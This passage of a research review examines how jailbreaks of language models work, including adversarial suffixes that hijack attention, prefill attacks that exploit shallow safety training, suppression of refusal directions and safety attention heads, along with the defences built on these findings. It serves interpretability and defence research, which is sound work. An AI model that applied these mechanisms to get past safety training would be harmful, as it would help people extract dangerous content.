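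Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured how much attention the request loses during a jailbreak. For every head in every layer, they divided the attention the request receives with the jailbreak by the attention it receives without it, both measured as the model chooses its first word. A ratio of 1 means the request has lost no attention.

In tests on 100 harmful requests, the ratio dropped in all four models (7 to 9 billion parameters) as the suffix became effective. In Gemma2-9B the median fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. The suffix had the same number of tokens at both points, so the drop comes from the choice of tokens, not the added length. Arditi and colleagues had found the shift in eight heads chosen for their role in refusal. This result shows a similar loss across the whole model, so it is less specific to refusal. A model that attends less to the request in general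 should also get worse at answering it, which may be one reason some suffixes produce agreement but no useful answer.

Hu and colleagues call the loss of attention universal to jailbreaks because they also found it with automatically refined prompt templates and with prompts that fill the context with examples. For these, they replaced random parts of a working jailbreak with a placeholder. The more of the jailbreak they left intact, the more often it succeeded and the less attention the request received. But the placeholder removes everything the replaced text contributed, including story and examples, so attention and success could both change without either causing the other. The claim is much better supported for suffixes because of the knockout experiments.

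### Turning down the strongest contributions

If hijacking makes suffixes work, reducing it should protect the model. Ben-Tov and colleagues built a defence that finds the top 1% of attention contributions and damps them while the model runs, without retraining. On three models, the attack success rate fell from 60% to 9%, 16% and 24%, while scores on measures of ordinary usefulness fell by about two points or less.

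Damping only slightly reduced the model's ordinary performance. This matters for the argument as well as for the defence, because performance would have dropped more if damping worked by breaking the model. But like the knockout, the result doesn't favour either account. It is also weaker evidence about how secure the defence is than about how the suffixes work. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for suffixes that spread their influence more evenly, and testing the defence on suffixes that work against an undefended model doesn't show whether it would stop those.

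Hu and colleagues tried nearly the opposite defence, attention sharpening, which makes each head concentrate more heavily on the tokens it already weights most. It divides the attention scores over the user's prompt by a number T below 1 before converting them into weights. With T = 0.5, a head that splits its attention 60 to 40 between two tokens would split it about 69 to 31. Attention sharpening also reduced attack success, roughly as well as Token Highlighter, an existing defence that weakens suspicious tokens in the prompt, and better than SmoothLLM, which alters the prompt at random.

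It is odd that both defences work, because if the suffix already has most of a head's attention, sharpening should give it even more. Hu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Some heads may still attend more to the request, in which case sharpening increases that attention and the model refuses. Or the heads may focus so completely on the jailbreak text that the model loses track of the request and gives the attacker a useless answer. Only the first would repair the safety mechanism. The attack's success rate would fall in either case, so telling them apart would require counting refusals separately from useless answers.

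Their tests of the two existing defences are easier to interpret. As they strengthened either defence, attacks succeeded less often and the model's attention returned to the request. Both defences alter the prompt's text, which plausibly breaks up the exact combination of tokens the suffix needs.

### The model can still tell that the request is harmful

*Representation Engineering* (Zou et al., 2023) reports an earlier finding that seems to point the other way. The paper examined whether a jailbroken model complies because it represents the request as safe. Zou and colleagues compared Vicuna-13B's activations on 64 harmful and 64 benign instructions and extracted directions that track harmfulness. These directions distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with more than 90% accuracy on new examples.

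When the team added an automatic jailbreak suffix, Vicuna rejected only 16% of harmful instructions, but its activations still separated them from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy. Zou and colleagues concluded that the model must have complied for some reason other than mistaking the instructions for harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues note that this contrasts with their own result, in which the suffix heavily suppressed the direction they measured.

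The two results are probably about different things. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness most clearly at the end of the user's instruction, and the decision to refuse at the template tokens that follow. A suffix could therefore leave the representation of harmfulness largely intact and still weaken the one for refusal. This is also plausible because the request comes before the suffix, so the suffix can't change what the model has computed over the request, only how much of that information reaches later tokens.

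However, the harm signal could be weaker than before and still allow 90% accuracy. A classifier only needs harmful requests to score higher than harmless ones, and they could still do so after the suffix had lowered every score. Vicuna also fails to refuse some harmful requests even without a suffix, so recognising harm may have been only weakly linked to refusing in the first place.

Zou and colleagues also strengthened the harmfulness signal inside the model, which then went back to rejecting most harmful instructions, including those with a suffix. This result is encouraging for defence, but it doesn't distinguish between the two accounts.

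### Where suppression is not enough

There is fairly good evidence that a GCG suffix does more than supply the first word, at least on the models whose internals researchers have examined, which are mostly small. The June 2025 version of the paper by Ben-Tov and colleagues uses models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the largest model in the other suffix studies for which this report gives model sizes has 13 billion. Later work has sometimes treated the question as settled. *HARC*, from July 2026, leaves GCG out of its comparison of jailbreaks because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed that kind of attack, but their analysis covers only one suffix and one model with 1.8 billion parameters.

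There is also reason to doubt that suffixes only suppress the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues compared their edit with GCG attacks on the same 159 harmful requests, using each model's default system prompt.

| Model | Refusal direction removed | One suffix for all requests | Separate suffix for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 20.0% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
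| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 5.5% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 73.3% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 75.5% | 83.5% |

The percentages are attack success rates. A single suffix for all requests does about as well as removing the direction, as expected if the suffix works by suppressing that direction. In Qwen, a separate suffix for each request also does about as well. But in Llama-2 the separate suffixes do much better, and in the 70B model they succeed eight times as often as removing the direction.

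The comparison is uneven, because searching for a new suffix for each request gives an attacker more chances. Still, no suffix can suppress the refusal direction more thoroughly than an edit that deletes it, so the additional successes must come from something else. They could come from other refusal directions, or from priming, since a suffix fitted to one request can push the model towards answering that request in particular.

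A suffix that hijacks attention from the request may also draw it away from the safety instructions in Llama-2's system prompt. Deleting the refusal direction would not have this effect. Measuring how much attention Llama-2 gives its system prompt during these attacks would be a simple way to test for it.

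## Writing the start of the model's answer

An adversarial suffix is part of the prompt, so the model processes it while still determining whether to refuse. This makes it hard to separate priming from suppressing refusal. In a prefill attack, the attacker leaves the request unchanged and writes the first words of the model's answer, which come after the whole prompt. Prefilling should therefore be the jailbreak most likely to work purely by priming.

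### What safety training changes, token by token

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues measured how much safety training changes a model's predictions at each point in an answer. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. First, they had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 330 harmful instructions. Then they gave each chat model and its base model an instruction plus the first few tokens of the harmful answer, and compared the two models' predictions for the next token.

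Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the chat model gives token v the probability p(v) and the base model gives it q(v), the divergence is the sum over the vocabulary

D = Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v)).

The divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. For example, with only two possible tokens, the divergence is 1.76 if the chat model splits its probability 90 to 10 and the base model splits it 10 to 90. If the splits are 60 to 40 and 50 to 50, the divergence is 0.02.

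In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the next words much as the base model would have. The term "shallow alignment" is based on this measurement.

In ordinary use, safety training only needs to make the first words of a refusal likely, because base models already continue refusals well. Llama-2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its answers with an apology and "but I cannot". The same opening reduced Gemma's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

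The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose safety training cuts the probability of the opening from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the probability of the rest at 0.8. The chance of a harmful answer then falls from 40% to 0.08%, and the model looks very safe. A prefill sets the probability of the opening to 1, which raises the chance of a harmful answer to 80%.

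Real models resist somewhat better than that. When Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from near zero to 42%. It was 56% with 20 tokens and 57% with 40. More than 40% of the attacks still failed with 40 tokens prefilled, so safety training must have had some effect later in the answer.

### Why the change stays near the start

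Those results are from 2024, and the models are now old. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where the divergence was about 1.8 at the start of the answer and about 0.5 later. A four-token prefill succeeded 47.5% of the time.

They also tested whether the small difference that remains later in the answer matters. At each step, they found the tokens that the base model rated as more likely than the chat model did, and lowered their scores in proportion to the gap. Prefill attacks then succeeded only 0.2% of the time, and most scores on ordinary benchmarks changed by only a point or two. So the chat model's later predictions still lean towards safety, but too weakly to prevent a harmful answer, as the priming account predicts. However, the correction was drastic, raising the divergence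 to between 6 and 10, several times what safety training had produced even at the start of the answer.

Training may work this way partly because, as Qi and colleagues point out, people who write example answers rarely write one that begins with harmful instructions and then refuses. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap because it scores the model's own answers, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to learn from.

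Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on training. Training on a refusal lowers the loss −ln p, where p is the model's probability for the correct next token. The gradient on that token's score has size 1 − p, so it is 0.9 when p is 0.1 but only 0.05 when p is 0.95. After "I cannot", the base model already gives the rest of the refusal a fairly high probability, so training changes the model less there.

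Their proof assumes that these later probabilities are close to 1. In the two Llama base models they tested, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5. That is high for ordinary prose, which can continue in many ways, but the push at 0.5 is still half its maximum. The mechanism probably accounts for only part of the concentration at the start.

A second experiment by Lyu and colleagues is more useful for understanding priming. They started the model's answer with a refusal, cut it off at a random point, and inserted a short piece of a harmful answer. On Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B, more than 75% of these attacks succeeded. On a version of the Llama model with extra training on plain refusals, inserting 25 harmful tokens succeeded 76.6% of the time after a partial refusal and 75.3% at the very start of the answer.

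A prefill must therefore do more than skip the refusal. In these tests the answer already contained a refusal, sometimes a long one, but the model continued the most recent text instead. Priming explains this easily, while suppression explains it only if a few harmful words can switch refusal off even after the model has begun to refuse.

How shallow the change is depends on the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that, at tokens 20 to 100, suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, found that their divergence from the base model was high throughout the answer.

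### Prefills on newer models

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) ran the largest study of prefills, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. They tried 23 kinds of prefill on 50 recent open models, using 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attacker who tried every kind would get a harmful answer to nearly every request from nearly all the models. Larger models in a family were generally no safer than smaller ones.

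But an opening that only agrees to the request no longer works very well. Struppek and colleagues tested six large recent models and found that generic agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests on average, even though they counted a request as a success if any of five versions worked. Agreement that also named the subject of the request succeeded on 47.1%.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more complete loss of refusals. With a 25-token prefill, the refusal rate fell from almost 100% to below 10% in several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell more slowly as the prefill grew, but it was below 25% at 100 tokens. The two studies used different judges, requests and prefills. Zhang and colleagues used the beginnings of harmful answers as prefills, which give the model far more to continue than a polite yes does.

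### The model still represents the harm

Zhang and colleagues also found that they could restore refusal by inserting the chat template tokens that normally open the model's turn partway through a harmful answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. In open models, a probe at the inserted tokens distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy, while a probe at the last word of the answer did much worse.

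This fits the earlier finding by Zhao and colleagues that the decision to refuse forms at the template tokens. A prefill starts the model past that point, and inserting the tokens again gives refusal another chance to form. The prefill evidently had not disabled refusal permanently. But the new tokens also interrupt the sentence the model was continuing, so they may weaken the tendency to comply as well as restore refusal. The probe may also be detecting the harmful text already in the answer rather than the model's original judgement of the request.

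In experiments published in July 2026, Kwon tested a three-word agreeing prefill, mainly on the chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 100 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, the prefill reduced that model's refusals from 100% to 3%. A probe at the end of the prompt gave an average harm score of 0.975 to the requests that the model answered, against 0.055 for benign requests. The prefill comes after that point, so it could not have changed the score. The high score shows that the model had detected the harm, so a failure to detect it can't explain why the model complied.

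The prefill had the same effect in three other small models and a somewhat weaker effect in larger ones. Refusals fell from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft.

The harm judgement still influences what the model does. Kwon weakened the prefill until the model refused 41 requests and answered 29. If we pick one request from each group at random, the refused one has the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. The effect is modest and the sample is small, but the result held up after Kwon adjusted for the length of the request and the number of alarming words. This suggests that the harm judgement still pushes the model towards refusal, but a strong enough prefill outweighs it.

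### Putting refusal back

Kwon then tried three ways of restoring refusal while leaving the prefill in place.

| Intervention | Refusal | Control | Refusal with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the harmfulness direction to the first half of the response | 42% | Add it to the second half at double strength | 6% |
| Add the model's own refusing state to the first half | 74% | Add a random vector of the same length | 0% |
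| Block early attention to the prefill | 24% | Block the same amount of attention elsewhere | 1% |

The "response" in these experiments consists of the prefill and 18 new tokens (words or pieces of words), so its first half is the prefill plus about seven of those tokens.

Adding the harmfulness direction everywhere restored 41% of refusals, and adding it to only the first half worked as well. Adding it only at the token where the answer starts restored 9%. In a separate run, the harmfulness direction restored 48% and random directions restored 14% on average, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the model. The direction also has to be added to the prefill itself. When Kwon added it only to the words the model had written, refusal rose to 3% at most.

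Kwon computed the refusing state by averaging the residual stream over early answer tokens when the model was refusing normally, then subtracting the same average taken when it was complying with the prefill. The averages came from 260 requests, and the test used 100 others. Adding the difference restored the refusal rate to 74%, but raised it only from 12% to 18% on benign requests with the same prefill. In Phi-3-mini, a second small model, adding the difference restored the refusal rate to 69%, compared with 2% for a random vector.

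This is a much better result than the earlier patch that restored refusal even when it used benign activations. It shows that the early part of the answer carries the choice between refusing and complying. It doesn't show whether the prefill changed refusal or compliance, because the difference between a refusing state and a complying one contains both. In the two-score picture, adding that difference raises r and lowers c.

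Adding the harmfulness direction restored 86% of refusals after a one-word prefill, but only 6% to 12% after a long one that committed the model to detailed instructions. This would be expected if prefills work by priming, because a longer prefill that primes more strongly should be harder to overcome. But the result could also mean that a longer prefill suppresses refusal more strongly.

### The same cut in a model with no safety training

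Blocking attention is more informative because experimenters can do it in a base model. In the chat model, blocking attention from the early part of the answer to the prefill raised refusals from 3% to 24%. Blocking it only later in the answer did almost nothing, and halving the early attention had no effect.

For the base model, Kwon counted harmful content instead of refusals. The results for both kinds of model are below.

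| Model | Prefill alone | Early attention to prefill blocked | Matched amount blocked elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B chat | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B chat | 16% | 0% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 68% | 30% | 66% |

The percentages are the share of answers with harmful content. At 1.5 billion parameters, blocking attention to the prefill removed 65% of the harmful content in the chat model and 61% in the base model. If the prefill had been suppressing a strong refusal signal in the chat model, blocking attention to it should have reduced harmful content much more there than in the base model, which has no such signal. The reductions were nearly equal, which is the best single piece of evidence for priming in the research on prefills.

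The comparison does not rule out that a small amount of suppression also occurs in the chat model. A base model may also have learned some refusals from its training text, although it refuses far less than a chat model.

The matched control also has a weakness. It blocks the same amount of attention, but to prompt tokens, which are further from the answer. The prefill comes immediately before the answer, so blocking attention to it may disrupt the model's continuation more than blocking a similar share of attention to the prompt. This disruption could account for some of the fall in harmful content. The explanation would still be ordinary text continuation rather than suppression, but the result would be weaker evidence that the prefill's agreeable meaning matters. Applying the same block to a harmless prefill in the same position would help to separate the effect of position from the effect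 of meaning.

Kwon also replaced the input to the MLPs, which get information from the prefill only through attention, with what it would have been under the cut. Changing this input alone lowered the probability of the compliant next word by 21 percentage points in the chat model and 25 in the base model, compared with 7 and 5 for matched controls. It barely raised the probability of refusing. So both routes Kwon tested have an effect that doesn't require safety training.

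There was one difference between the models. When the attention cut made compliant words less likely, some of the lost probability went to words that open a refusal. Kwon measured the share as

share = gain in probability of refusing words ÷ loss in probability of compliant words.

For each percentage point that the compliant words lost, the refusing words gained 0.24 points in the chat model and 0.03 in the base model. The total gains differed by much less than this eightfold ratio, because the compliant words lost only 5.6 points in the chat model, against 17 in the base model. The refusing words therefore gained about 1.3 points in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model.

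This remainder comes from safety training, but it fits either account. The prefill might have been suppressing refusal, which recovered when the attention stopped. Or refusal might be a chat model's default when no other response is likely. Kwon measures the size of the effect but doesn't claim to distinguish the two accounts.

### Agreement without harm

An answer that opens by agreeing isn't necessarily harmful. Kwon kept the harmful requests but used a prefill that agreed to write a poem. The model almost never refused, but none of its answers contained harmful instructions, compared with 47% of answers with the ordinary prefill.

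The experiment shows that a lack of refusal is a poor measure of a successful jailbreak. The agreeable words alone did not produce a harmful answer, but they could still have suppressed refusal while steering the model towards a poem. The direction the text has taken also matters, which may be why Struppek and colleagues found generic agreement much less effective than agreement about the request itself.

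### Why only a quarter of refusals return

Blocking attention to the prefill restores refusal in only 24% of cases, which may seem low if the prefill works by priming. One reason is that the blocking starts too late to affect the model's first new word. That word is usually a step towards complying, and later words can attend to it even when they can't attend to the prefill, so its own words prime the model in place of the attacker's.

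Another reason is that a model can stop giving harmful instructions without refusing. In the small chat model, 3% of answers under the prefill were refusals and 51% contained harmful content, which leaves 46% that were neither, if no answer was both. After the cut, 24% were refusals and 18% contained harmful content, which leaves 58%. This is clearer in the larger chat model (7 billion parameters), where the cut removed all the harmful content the scorer could find, but refusals fell from 24% to 20%. Whether refusals replace harmful answers seems to depend on the model.

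The scoring adds some uncertainty. Kwon detected refusals by matching stock phrases, so a model that declined in unusual words would count as complying. The automatic check for harmful content also misses some cases. In a separate sample of 48 answers that were not refusals, it found harmful procedures in 36, and reading the rest by hand raised the number to 45. In the small models, the refusal and harmful-content scores moved in opposite directions, so the main results are unlikely to come from the phrase list.

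One researcher did all of this work, and nearly all the harmful requests came from AdvBench. The attention experiments cover two families of chat model, but the base-model comparison covers only Qwen. In a 14-billion-parameter model, Kwon confirmed that the prefill works and that the model still represents the harm, but did not repeat the attention cut. Lyu and colleagues provide some independent support. Using different models and a different attack, they reached a similar explanation based on how base models continue text.

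### Evidence that the refusal signal fades

The main conflicting evidence comes from *J-Anchor* (November 2026), in which Yang, Zhao and Li followed signals for harmfulness and refusal through the prefill, token by token, in models including Llama-3.1-8B. They used another team's published estimates of how a change at each layer affects the model's final output on average to find directions that promote refusing words, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and others that promote words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". They scaled the readings so that zero is the average for benign text.

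Both signals weakened during the prefill, but refusal weakened faster. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal had fallen to the level for benign text, while the harmfulness signal was still above that level. In attacks that failed, the refusal signal was stronger while the model was writing its answer. Yang and colleagues call this weakening refusal-state erosion, and it looks like suppression during the answer.

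However, their refusal signal measures the model's tendency towards refusal words, which should fall in the middle of an agreeing sentence whatever the cause. "Sorry" is unlikely to follow a phrase that promises instructions. The signal may therefore be closer to r − c than to r, in which case priming predicts the same fall. Kwon's readings are a reason for caution, because a harmless prefill about a fun fact lowered the harm reading even more than the attack did. Running neutral prefills of the same length on the same harmful requests would show how much of the erosion comes from the wording.

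Yang and colleagues also built a defence that restores the refusal signal to a level based on its strength before the prefill, and it substantially reduced attack success in four models. The signal is therefore useful for controlling the model's behaviour. But strengthening refusal should help whether the prefill suppressed it or outweighed it, so the defence's success doesn't show which happened. For now, priming explains most of what researchers have measured in prefills, though suppression during the answer may also contribute.

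It is less clear how far this extends to the most capable models, which don't always continue the text in their own turn. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models harmless either-or questions on which they had stable preferences, then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice. When the inserted text was reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference 48.6% of the time. When the text was the start of the answer, which is closer to a jailbreak, the model returned to its preference without identifying the text as inserted in 12% of cases. In another 28%, it followed the text but identified it as inserted when asked afterwards.

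Some of that resistance may come from the model keeping to a preference rather than from anything like refusal, and the resistance could be stronger or weaker when the text is harmful. Claude Sonnet 4's low refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens suggests that a large commercial model can still continue harmful text instead of refusing.

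## Attention heads that continue and attention heads that refuse

The same words can be a prefill or part of the user's message, depending on which side of the chat template tokens they fall. Deng and colleagues tested the effect of this difference. They took harmful requests and added a short agreeable opening that promises instructions, either at the end of the user's turn or just after it, as a prefill. The models usually refused when the opening was in the user's turn. When it was a prefill, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 16% of the requests from AdvBench, 26% from JailbreakBench and 58% from MaliciousInstruct, a third public collection that includes milder requests, such as how to win trust with false flattery.

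This attack, which the team calls a continuation-triggered jailbreak, is in practice a prefill, because text after the user's turn is in the model's own turn. The team explains it as a competition between continuing and refusing, which is a version of the priming account, and looked for the attention heads responsible for each.

### Finding the heads

Ordinary activation patching changes one component and lets everything after it change too, so the measured effect includes any changes this causes in other heads. Path patching avoids this by freezing the other attention heads at their original values, so the change can reach the output only along the chosen path. The method comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of one grammatical skill in the small model GPT-2.

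Deng and colleagues scored each head by how much of the jailbreak's effect on the next word it accounts for:

score = D(refusing run, jailbroken run) − D(refusing run, patched run),

where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the jailbreak moves the predictions 3 units away from the refusing run, and patching one head brings them back to 2, that head scores 1. The paper describes the patch as copying a head's output from the jailbroken run into the refusing one, which can't be right for this score. A head that did nothing would leave the refusing run unchanged and get the highest possible score. The formula makes sense if the copying goes the other way, so this may be a slip in the description.

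Most heads had little effect. The team took the ten with the highest scores, set each one's output to zero during the jailbreak, and counted harmful answers. They called a head a safety head if zeroing it made the attack succeed more often, and a continuation head if zeroing it made the attack succeed less often. They then zeroed three heads of each kind together, or multiplied their output by five.

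| Requests | Unchanged | Safety heads zeroed | Safety heads × 5 | Continuation heads zeroed | Continuation heads × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 34.0% | 4.4% | 11.2% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 38.0% | 16.0% | 20.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 75.0% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 92.0% |

These are attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat, as judged by GPT-4. Zeroing three random heads changed them by a point or less.

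Zeroing the heads is better evidence of what they do at their normal strength than the fivefold results, though those are the most striking. Without the three continuation heads, the attack still succeeded about three quarters as often as before. Either many other heads also contribute to the model's tendency to continue, or much of that tendency doesn't pass through attention heads that this method can find.

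### Recognising harm or refusing

A safety head could help the model recognise that a request is harmful or help turn that judgement into a refusal. To find out which, Deng and colleagues used a reply-inversion test adapted from Zhao and colleagues. They asked the model whether a request was harmful and told it to answer only yes or no. For a harmful request, the correct answer is "yes", which is also the agreeable answer, so recognising harm favours "yes" while a tendency to refuse favours "no".

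| Strength of safety heads | Llama-2-7B: harmful requests recognised | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful requests recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.5% | 97.1% |
| 1 (normal) | 89.0% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| 5 | 96.2% | 44.6% |

Llama-2 gets much worse at recognising harmful requests without its safety heads, and better when they are strengthened. Even with the heads at five times their normal strength, the model called only 2% of harmless requests harmful, so they don't simply push it towards answering "yes". The team concludes that these heads mainly help Llama-2 recognise harm.

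Qwen2.5 recognises harm just as well without its safety heads, but much worse when their output is multiplied by four or five. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that the heads produce refusal, which interferes with saying "yes". The first result is good evidence that recognition doesn't depend on the heads. The second is weaker evidence that refusal interferes, since such a large increase could also disrupt the answer in some other way.

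### Steering with both groups

The team then used the heads to build a defence, called head competition steering. For each new word, the model runs three times: once normally, once with the safety heads amplified, and once with the continuation heads amplified. The defence combines the logits from the three runs as

steered logits = base logits + α × (safety logits − continuation logits),

and picks the token with the highest result. In this made-up example, α is 2 and there are only two possible tokens.

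| Next token | Base | Safety heads amplified | Continuation heads amplified | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a refusal | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 + 2 × (3 − 1.5) = 5 |
| Continues the harmful answer | 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4 + 2 × (3.5 − 4.5) = 2 |

The probability of refusing rises from 12% to 95%. Where the two amplified runs agree, the subtraction gives zero and the model behaves normally.

On JailbreakBench, steering reduced the attack success rate in Qwen2.5 from 36% to 9%, while the same procedure with random heads reduced it only to 30%. On MaliciousInstruct, the rate fell from 68% to 7%, compared with 67% for random heads. The team chose α using the same two datasets, which makes steering look slightly more effective than it is, but Qwen2.5's rate was at most 18% on both datasets for all four values they tried.

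Steering also lowered Qwen2.5's score on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following, from 72.5% to 61.6%. Steering random heads lowered it to 65.1%, so most of the loss seems to come from the procedure rather than from the choice of heads. When the team trained a copy of the model to imitate the steered one, the copy kept the protection and recovered nearly all of the lost score.

This is good evidence that the method found heads that matter. But steering, like other ways of restoring refusal, should help whether the attack primed a harmful answer or suppressed refusal.

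### How much of the competition is built in

The two groups are opposed partly because of how Deng and colleagues defined them. Any set of heads that affects the attack will contain some whose removal helps it and some whose removal hinders it. The definitions don't guarantee that so few heads would have such large effects, or that amplifying them would do the reverse of removing them. But a safety head could work by strengthening refusal or by weakening compliance, and we can't tell which from the attack's success rate.

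To show that refusal was intact but outweighed, the team would need to compare the safety heads' output during the jailbreak with their output when the model refuses the same request. Rescaling the heads doesn't provide that comparison. Amplifying the continuation heads in Llama-2's base model would also be useful. If that increased harmful content there too, the heads would probably be part of ordinary text continuation, as Kwon's attention cuts in base models suggest.

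The measurements also have limits. The team stopped every answer after 32 tokens, reasoning that refusing and continuing both show up early. This cutoff would miss an answer that starts by refusing and later complies, or the reverse. They tested one kind of attack on two models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and left suffixes, role-play and long conversations to future work.

Kwon removed each of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B in turn, and the model still refused every plain harmful request. Removing a whole layer of attention from the middle of the model made no difference either. These results may still be compatible with safety heads, because a head can matter during an attack without being necessary for refusal in general. Kwon tested plain requests, where the refusal score may be much higher than the compliance score. In the made-up formula from earlier, lowering the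 refusal score r from 6 to 5 when the compliance score c is 2 reduces the chance of refusal only from 98% to 95%. If a jailbreak has already raised c to 6, the same change reduces it from 50% to 27%.

### Measuring the two sides separately

*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the *JailbreakScope* team, measured both sides more directly. It identified the head in Llama-2-7B that contributes most to refusing words on harmful requests and the head that contributes most to agreeing words on harmless ones, then recorded both under seven kinds of jailbreak. In the table, 1 is the refusal head's normal level for a harmful request and the agreement head's normal level for a harmless one.

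| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| GCG suffix | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GPTFuzz (mutated prompt templates) | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| DeepInception (nested fictional scenes) | 0.10 | 1.00 |

On these readings, the suffix and PAIR look like pure priming, GPTFuzz looks like pure suppression, and DeepInception does both. The paper summarizes every method as suppressing refusal and strengthening agreement, which obscures this difference. The pattern also varies between models. In Llama-3-8B, the suffix lowered the refusal head to 0.85, and GPTFuzz lowered it only to 0.87.

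The suffix result is surprising because Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix sharply reduced the refusal signal in Qwen 1.8B. Both results could be right, since the models differ and one late head is only a small part of the signal. Several of the readings are also within a thousandth of the normal level, which is oddly close for averages over different prompts.

He and colleagues also found prompts for which the 32-token limit would give the wrong result. Given some AutoDAN prompts, which come from an evolutionary search, Llama-2 began by refusing while its refusal head was active. The head's activity then faded, and the model gave the harmful answer.

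### Harm features that survive an attack

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) asked which attention heads an attack disables and which it leaves working. They tested Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B with attacks including GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and prompts filled with examples. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbroken one, which left 176 pairs for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2 out of about 10,000 attempts.

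Yin and colleagues started from the refusal direction in a middle layer and worked backwards through each head's weights to find what output from that head would contribute to it. They then measured each head's contribution at the end of the prompt for harmless, harmful and jailbroken requests. Most of the heads that distinguished harmful from harmless requests behaved much the same under attack, but others changed substantially. In Llama-3, 21 heads became less active, mostly in the first four layers, and 17 became more active, mostly in layers 5 to 12. They call the heads that became less active adversarially compromised heads and those that became more active safety-aligned heads.

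To test the compromised heads, researchers gave the model plain harmful requests and pushed the heads' output away from refusal. Doing this to eight heads raised the attack success rate from about zero to 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2. Changing random heads gave only 4.0% and 10.2%, even with about 20 heads. The attacks worked without an added agreeable opening, which is further evidence that suppressing refusal is enough to jailbreak a model. The experiment doesn't show that real attacks push these heads as hard. In Llama-3-70B, changing eight heads did almost nothing, and it took about 40 to reach a similar rate.

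The claim that harm features survive needs more qualification. The team measured them along the refusal direction, so they may have more to do with refusal than with harm. They were also considerably weaker in jailbroken requests, with average activity in Llama-2's middle layers falling to 0.222 from 0.397 for plain harmful requests. That average ignores sign, so it also counts heads that push against refusal as active.

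It's also unclear what the safety-aligned heads respond to. When Yin and colleagues divided each head's activity among the words of the prompt, the harmful request affected the compromised and safety-aligned heads about equally, but the attack's wording suppressed the compromised heads and activated the safety-aligned ones. The safety-aligned heads may therefore be reacting to the strange text of a jailbreak rather than to the harm in the request. Putting harmless requests inside the same attack templates would help settle this.

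### A contest or a failed relay

If harm-related activity survives a jailbreak and the model still complies, there are two possible reasons. A signal to refuse may reach the output but be outweighed by a stronger signal to comply. Or the model may detect the harm but pass on too little of that information to produce a refusal. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) call this link between detecting harm and refusing the safety relay.

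Yin and colleagues' results better fit the explanation that the refusal signal isn't fully passed on, because the attacks weaken early heads that feed the refusal direction. But some activity along that direction remains in the middle layers, and the study doesn't trace what happens to it afterwards. It could fade before the output, or reach the output but be too weak to outweigh the activity that favors continuing.

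Chowdhury and colleagues tested for such a path in Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced the output of three heads in layer 15 with what those heads produce when the prompt has no fictional scenario, and the rate of harmful answers fell by 56.2 percentage points. Inserting the heads' fictional-scenario output into prompts without the scenario raised the rate by only 20.5 points. When they held later components fixed to see whether the effect passed through them, the results were no different from those of matched controls. The heads therefore influence refusal, but how their effect reaches the model's answer is still unknown.

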